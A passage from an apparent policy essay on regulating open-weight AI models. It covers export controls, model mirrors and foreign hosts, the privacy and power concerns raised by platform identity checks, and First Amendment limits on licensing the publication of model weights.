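Chip controls can slow the training of new models and make large-scale use more expensive, but they don't help a releaser identify its deployers. Liability for hosts could make deployers harder to identify. A provider that risked a penalty for serving a Chinese model might drop it, and its customers would then have to run the model where no provider could observe them.

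An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wants a copy, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. This is a strong argument against controlling every open model, but a weaker one against a rule covering only the few whose measured abilities are dangerous, because the purpose of that rule would be to end unrestricted access.

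### Mirrors, foreign hosts and displaced use

People can get around a restriction that applies only in one country or on one company's website. If Hugging Face removed a model, ModelScope or a file-sharing network could still supply it. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, draws a similar lesson from the Anthropic order, which lasted less than three weeks and was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup Not an Overhaul* warns that broad controls may send models through other jurisdictions and make them harder for governments to track.

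Image generators provide some evidence that models banned from one platform move to another. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned models that imitate real people. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Users had moved them to another large public platform, which could also remove them.

Finding another source for a restricted model also takes effort. Someone determined to attack a hospital will look for a mirror, but a careless start-up will usually take whatever its normal provider offers. Even the determined attacker needs expensive hardware, or a willing host, to run a model as large as GLM-5.3. Restrictions at large intermediaries can therefore reduce casual misuse and careless deployment, though counting every user who leaves as one who stopped would overstate the reduction.

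Foreign hosts would matter less if their governments imposed similar duties. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that China was considering export restrictions that could cover open-weight models, while the US was preparing measures against Chinese companies. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks China hasn't decided how to balance its support for open models with its equally firm insistence on control. Shared rules on warnings and misuse would help a clinic that uses a model from abroad, but restrictions aimed at a rival's models would not.

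### Privacy and the power of platforms

Identity checks would create records of who downloaded which model, and those records could leak or interest a government. Platforms can be breached, as Hugging Face was in 2026. A journalist or dissident may have good reason to use a model anonymously, and companies may not want competitors to learn what they are testing.

However, much of this information isn't necessary. An inference provider can forward a warning to the start-up without telling the releaser who received it. Platforms could check identities only for models above a danger threshold and delete the records after a fixed period. Neither measure would satisfy someone who objects to any register, but the medical chat model in the triage case would never need one.

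Duties for intermediaries could also concentrate power. Hugging Face is already the main site for finding open models, so a rule that made it judge their safety would let one company's staff decide which models most developers can easily find. Small inference providers would struggle to pay for monitoring whose cost Amazon can spread over millions of customers. Mishcon de Reya raises a related worry that limits on access favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated actors. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* defends open weights because they keep customers from being locked into one provider.

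Lawmakers can limit this power by keeping the duties narrow. A platform can forward a warning without judging whether a model is acceptable, but removing a model requires that judgement. The platform should therefore give reasons for a removal and let the uploader appeal, as EU law already requires for much of the content that platforms take down. Monitoring duties could apply only to providers above a certain number of customers, but abusers would then have an obvious reason to use smaller ones.

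### Free-speech limits on licensing publication

In the United States, a rule that requires government permission before publication is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional, but it isn't clear that publishing weights counts as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The court's reasoning may not extend to weights, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and people don't read weights.

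In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Mark and Scher, who want legal means of constraining dangerous AI, think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still classify government restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint. In *Comments on open foundation models* (2024), the civil-liberties group CDT likewise told the government that it may need to tailor its measures to the First Amendment.

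In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) suggests building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film licensing in 1965, requiring the censor to decide quickly, go to court to uphold a ban, and prove that the film was unprotected. A licensing agency for models could work under similar rules, but it would need to finish its tests within weeks and show a judge evidence that it might prefer to keep secret.

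The First Amendment restrains governments, so Z.AI and Hugging Face can choose to delay or gate a release. A rule requiring inference providers to know their customers should also be easier to defend than one requiring a licence to publish weights, because it regulates a commercial service and leaves everyone free to post and download the weights. The rule's main weakness is that a deployer with enough hardware can still download the weights and run the model without an inference provider.
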